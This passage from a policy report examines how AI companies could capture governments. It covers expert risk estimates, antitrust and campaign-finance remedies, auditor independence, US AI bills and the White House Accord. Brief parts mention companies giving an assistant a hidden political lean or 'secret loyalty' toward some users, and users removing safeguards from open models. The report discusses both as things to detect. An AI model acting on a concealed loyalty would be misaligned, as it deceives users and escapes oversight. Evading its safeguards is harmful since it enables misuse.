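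The number itself may also be unreliable. Only 80 of the 272 experts listed power centralization as an area of expertise, and people who specialize in a risk may be unusually worried about it. The confidence interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so it doesn't account for a bias they all share. Even with practical measures in place, the experts gave at least a 5% chance of catastrophe to all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups. Either the threshold for catastrophe was quite low or many of the estimates were too high.

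Comparisons between risks are more informative, because the experts rated all of them on the same scale. They thought that practical measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from a race between AI developers or states by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, and the chance from power centralization by about two-fifths. This suggests that they considered concentrated power harder to deal with, although each expert had to imagine what the measures would be. When the whole panel chose their top three concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

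### Other forecasts

Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, at least 50 times lower than the Delphi figure for power centralization. Much of the gap comes from the definition, since a catastrophe in those tournaments meant about 800 million deaths. Experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Another tournament estimate put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. None of these estimates covers a world in which a few owners rule everyone else forever but the population survives.

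The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI in the coming century, but this doesn't cover capture either. Although his definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent dystopia, the estimate is for AI that isn't aligned with human values, and capture can happen with AI that obeys its owners.

In a 2008 chapter on totalitarianism, Bryan Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. He thought the chance was only 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, but 25% if it fell to one. These are one economist's guesses from before modern AI, and they concern governments rather than companies. Still, the 250-fold difference shows how much the estimated risk can depend on whether rival states survive.

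A forecast of catastrophic capture would have to estimate each step separately. Someone might think there is a 20% chance that AI companies capture a major government by 2050, a 10% chance that they then entrench themselves, and a 10% chance that entrenched power becomes permanent and severe. Multiplying these gives 0.2%. Someone else might choose 50%, 30% and 30%, which gives 4.5%, more than 20 times as much. Past cases help somewhat in estimating the first probability but much less with the last, because nobody has yet captured a state while having AI that could replace the people who might resist.

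## What could limit capture, and could the remedies make it worse?

Capture becomes a catastrophe only if several things go wrong in turn, so a remedy that halves the chance of any one of them roughly halves the total risk. AI companies would need market power, influence over politicians, uses of AI that outsiders can't see, and weak checks on what they do. Governments have tried remedies for all of these in other industries, with mixed results. Some remedies also create new dangers, by favouring companies that can easily afford to comply or by giving officials powers they could abuse.

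### Competition and wider access

Competition authorities can block a merger, break up a company or make it share technology with rivals. These measures usually aim to lower prices, but they may also limit companies' political influence. The economists Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti found that lobbying tends to rise after large American companies merge. This finding fits Olson's theory, since a merged company keeps more of the gain from a favourable law. But it doesn't show that the extra lobbying works, and separate companies can still lobby together through a trade association.

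The 1956 antitrust settlement with AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, is a good test of forced sharing. AT&T agreed to license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that other companies, especially young and small ones, then produced more inventions that built on those patents. They found no increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T kept its monopoly and bought from its own subsidiary. Access to a leading AI model might likewise do little for a small company that can reach customers only through one or two cloud providers.

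Courts are cautious about breaking up large technology companies. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search, but a year later refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google. Opponents of breaking up AI companies argue that the United States needs large ones to stay ahead of China. That argument depends on a lead lasting, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

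Governments can also pay for computing power that universities and smaller companies can use. Open models help too, but Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) doubt that these would be enough, because closed models may stay ahead and profiting from an open one still takes capital. Their paper, *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, proposes that journalists, researchers and others whose work trains AI bargain as a group. If 1,000 publishers each supply a thousandth of the news an AI company needs, the company can do without any one of them, but not all 1,000. American antitrust law may treat such a group as a cartel, so they ask regulators to clarify when group bargaining is legal. Laws that make platforms pay for news have worked better in Australia than in Canada, where Meta blocked news instead of paying.

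### Election money and lobbying

Brazil capped spending in its 2016 mayoral elections, more strictly in some towns than in others. Eric Avis and colleagues found that where the caps were tighter, more people ran, the candidates were less wealthy on average, and sitting mayors were less likely to be reelected. The United States can't easily copy this because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that limits on campaign spending violate free speech, and *Citizens United* extended that protection to companies. Civil-liberties groups as well as businesses have defended those rulings.

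Disclosure rules have firmer legal support, because the Supreme Court upheld them in *Citizens United*. Congress could require nonprofits that fund super PACs to name their large donors, which would show who gave most of Public First Action's money. Opponents reply that donors to unpopular causes could face harassment. They have a point, since in 1958 the Court stopped Alabama from demanding the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights group.

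Neither measure would affect the industry's influence between elections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their clients were evidently paying for the connection as well as the expertise. A longer ban on lobbying former colleagues would make such connections less valuable, but it might also discourage AI experts from working for the government, which badly needs them.

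### Finding hidden uses of AI

A company could give its assistant a political lean without breaking any campaign-finance law, so someone has to notice the lean before voters or legislators can respond. Published rules for model behaviour help because, if a company has promised that its assistant won't favour a party, a tester who finds that it does can show that the company broke its word or lost control of its product. An auditor who can examine the training data, hidden instructions and internal records has a better chance than an outside tester of finding a lean that only certain users see.

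An audit may be worthless if the company chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates when 59% did. In an experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, some plants instead got auditors who were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and sometimes checked by other inspectors. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than finding a hidden loyalty in an AI model, so AI auditors would have more room to be lenient.

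AI companies can reasonably object that each outsider with deep access might leak trade secrets or the model itself. There are also few qualified auditors, and many have worked for the companies or hope to.

Employees have access that auditors lack. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds. They found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% of those in other industries. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but it offers no such reward, and secretly helping a politician may not count as a catastrophic risk. Whistleblowing would also become a weaker safeguard as AI replaced the employees who might report misconduct.

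### AI for those who keep watch

Legislators, judges and auditors could use AI to catch up with the companies they oversee. A legislator's office could compare a 900-page bill with a lobbyist's draft in minutes, and an audit office could check every government contract instead of a sample. Brazil's experience suggests that more auditing would help. Its government used to choose towns for audits by lottery, and Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%.

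These institutions would probably buy their AI from the companies they are supposed to check. They could reduce the danger by using several suppliers or running open models on their own computers, and by employing people who can tell when a system is wrong. The US Congress gave up much of that ability in 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment to save money. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding AI research independently of the industry.

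Companies will have the same AI tools as their critics. AI might cut the cost of defending against a SLAPP (a lawsuit meant to silence critics) from $3 million to $300,000, but if it also made suits cheaper to file, a rich plaintiff could file ten and bring the defendant's total back to $3 million. Anti-SLAPP laws would therefore still be necessary.

### Do safety rules serve the biggest companies?

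A serious objection to remedies that involve rules for AI developers is that compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue loses 0.02% of it, while a start-up with $20 million loses half. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) also argues that large AI developers can afford heavy compliance costs that small ones can't.

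Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, may have helped Google against smaller rivals, even though Google hadn't wanted it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors. The websites mostly kept the big suppliers, including Google, and the market for suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

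Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has "enormous potential" for regulatory capture. He describes the harms that captured safety rules would probably cause and criticises several proposals for preventing them. This is a reason to be cautious about what such rules could become, but it doesn't establish that existing ones are captured.

Sincere people can help a captor without knowing it. The economist Bruce Yandle called this "bootleggers and Baptists", because bans on Sunday liquor sales pleased both the Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and the bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison explains how a bad rule could win wide support, but a good rule could have the same supporters.

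In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

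The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it doesn't protect medium-sized rivals. If a developer reaches $500 million in revenue and then faces $10 million in compliance costs, it loses 2% of its revenue, a hundred times the share that the $50 billion company loses. Anthropic could gain an advantage over such a rival even if its concern about safety is sincere. Sacks, who came to the White House from venture capital, had interests of his own. By Carpenter and Moss's test, he would have to show that Anthropic's lobbying moved the law away from the public interest, and he offered no such evidence.

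The industry's behaviour also counts against the idea that its biggest companies generally want safety laws. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill, even though it covered only the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google and Meta probably would not have fought the bill if they had expected it to protect them from competition, unless they thought they could get an even better outcome.

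### Safety work as a substitute for law

Yew and Judge (2025) make almost the opposite charge in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, arguing that companies use safety research to steer governments away from binding law and towards voluntary standards the companies control. For example, companies describe their tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies. But when California proposed a law, Anthropic cited the immaturity of the same science as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". This makes more research, which AI companies help fund, the obvious next step.

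The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because a test can be good enough to guide a company that is free to change it next month but too crude to write into law. Yew and Judge don't claim that safety techniques are ineffective, and their evidence shows that the companies' arguments are convenient, not that they changed the law. Their best example of a company getting what it asked for concerns open-source AI. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. Because open source has no agreed definition, an exemption that helps hobbyists may also help a company as large as Meta.

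In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare calls to wait for better evidence with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They found that one prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't list the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, so that legislators don't have to rely on what companies choose to disclose. Companies would also find it relatively hard to use such rules against their rivals, although even reporting imposes some burden.

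One place to look for evidence that companies are overwhelming regulators with technical material is their formal comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Self-citation was common among all types of commenters, and 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of it.

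Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information, but they didn't measure whether the comments changed any rules. Earlier studies they cite disagree about this, and some find that businesses influence final rules more than others do. A company with good access to officials may also have little need to cite many sources in a public comment. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 examples of capture patterns in 100 news articles about four AI policy events. Because that count comes from press coverage of a few contested events, it can't show how often the industry succeeds.

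### Who should be exempt?

Whether a safety rule helps the largest companies depends mostly on its design. They benefit from high fixed licensing costs, long approval delays, and standards copied from their own practices. Smaller developers do better if fees rise with revenue, the government provides free testing facilities, and the heaviest duties apply only above a size threshold.

Thresholds are hard to set, though. A threshold based on revenue may miss a rich start-up with a dangerous model and few customers. One based on training cost becomes outdated as costs fall. If training costs kept halving every eight months, a law that covered only models costing over $500 million would soon miss one as capable as today's $1 billion model. The agency would have to keep lowering the threshold, but Dickinson warns that American agencies often avoid updating their rules because the procedure has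 become slow and legally risky.

Exempting the wrong companies can make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which a general-purpose developer builds an AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. A weak safety standard that covers only the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no standard would. A plausible reason is that the developer does less safety work when the specialist has to meet the standard anyway. Stronger standards that cover both can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share. Specialists are often much smaller than developers, so regulating only the uses of AI could burden small companies and still fail to protect the public.

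### The White House Accord and three bills

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that each company has since agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

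Under the accord, each company writes its own standards and hires its own auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds the same weakness in earlier voluntary commitments, under which AI companies defined safety, tested themselves and interpreted the results. The accord adds outside auditors, who would be a much stronger check if the government assigned them, paid them from a common fund and published their findings. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

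Congress is considering stronger measures. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, with independent audits, incident reporting and duties that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft.

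Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares all three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Who sets the standards? | Who checks? | Who is most exposed to capture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Each company | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | The auditor |
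| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Not law | Mostly the companies, as it has no binding federal safety standards | Commerce regulator | Officials who rely on companies' own accounts |
| MONITOR Act | Not law | Commerce regulator | The same regulator, before release | Officials who approve models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, one Republican backer | Commerce regulator | Government evaluators inside companies | The evaluators |

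The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in some ways, making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Liability has an advantage over fixed compliance costs because a small developer pays nothing if its model harms nobody, but one large judgment could bankrupt it.

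The government's evaluators would know far more than outside inspectors, but spending every day with the people they were judging could compromise their independence. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally moved the inspectors it stations at power plants after at most seven years. Keeping the experts on the company's payroll is worse. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

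Housing the regulator in the Commerce Department is another weakness, because the department's main job is to promote American business. Before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the Minerals Management Service both collected revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety, and some of its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. The Obama administration abolished it and split its work among three new bodies, so that the officials who policed safety no longer collected revenue.

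None of these bills is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had left committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress that month and a president opposed to regulation. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. The new Democratic majorities could reintroduce these bills, but Trump could veto them.

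Some researchers would have private bodies regulate AI developers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses registering frontier models with the government and creating "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the required results and licensed private bodies compete to oversee companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would let developers opt in to private certification in return for some protection from lawsuits. Competition might bring in expertise that a government office can't afford. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, as banks did with the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Either plan would therefore need a government able to revoke a lenient regulator's licence, and that government could itself be captured.

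### Moving the danger to officials

A regulator strong enough to resist AI companies could also be strong enough to control them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, make companies help the intelligence services, demand secret access to their systems or punish companies that fell out of favour. The MONITOR Act would give officials particularly strong leverage. If a six-month delay cost a company $10 billion, an official could win a favour without rejecting its model, just by hinting that the review might take longer.

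The accord's leadership shows how both dangers could arise in one body. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force behind the accord, is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that helped fund Leading the Future. Another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, led the Federal Trade Commission when it opened the investigation of Media Matters that a judge later halted as retaliatory. Neither man's past shows that he will misuse his new role. But a critic of the AI industry could have reason to worry about who was supervising the accord, and so could an AI company that had offended the president.

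Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has shown that the government can punish an AI company without a new AI law. The usual safeguards for a regulator are deadlines for decisions, published reasons and the right to appeal to a court. These would weaken a threat of delay, except perhaps in national-security cases. Congress could also give the power to an independent commission with members from both parties. That would protect less than it once seemed to, since Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025.

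Rules for the government's own use of AI would address the problem more directly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* takes its title from the Senate's constitutional power to approve treaties and senior appointments. A similar vote on AI systems that control weapons or police would force the president to explain the plan to legislators who could reject it. A captured legislature might still approve it, but its members would have to vote on the record.

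### Concentrating AI or spreading it

If anyone can run a powerful model, a company can't silence a newspaper by cutting off its access to AI, and an official can't do it by pressuring the company. But terrorists can run the model too. If ten million people download it and one in a million wants to build a biological weapon, ten such people will have it. The developer could ban them if the model ran only on its own computers, but it can't recall copies they have already downloaded, and skilled users can often remove the safeguards.

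Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations makes misuse easier to prevent, but it makes capture more likely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that governments can monitor advanced AI through its chips, which come from very few suppliers and run in large, visible data centres. It lists the concentration of power among the risks of this approach. To limit that risk, it suggests exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls regularly and adding procedural safeguards. It also discusses requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, so that neither a company nor a government could start one alone.

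Delaying open release is a possible compromise. A developer could keep its best model closed for a year while hospitals and software companies prepared for it, then release it openly so that everyone eventually had it. But the delay would also give the developer a lead, which would matter more if AI were speeding up its own improvement. And it wouldn't help against a weapon for which no defence existed.

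The conflict is smaller if governments restrict particular abilities instead of whole models. A newspaper checking public contracts or a court reading evidence doesn't need help designing a virus, so developers could withhold that ability and still give both a very capable system. For open models, developers would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can add the missing knowledge. Computer security skills are harder to separate this way, because an independent auditor looking for a secret loyalty in a company's AI may need many of the same skills that a criminal would use to break into it.
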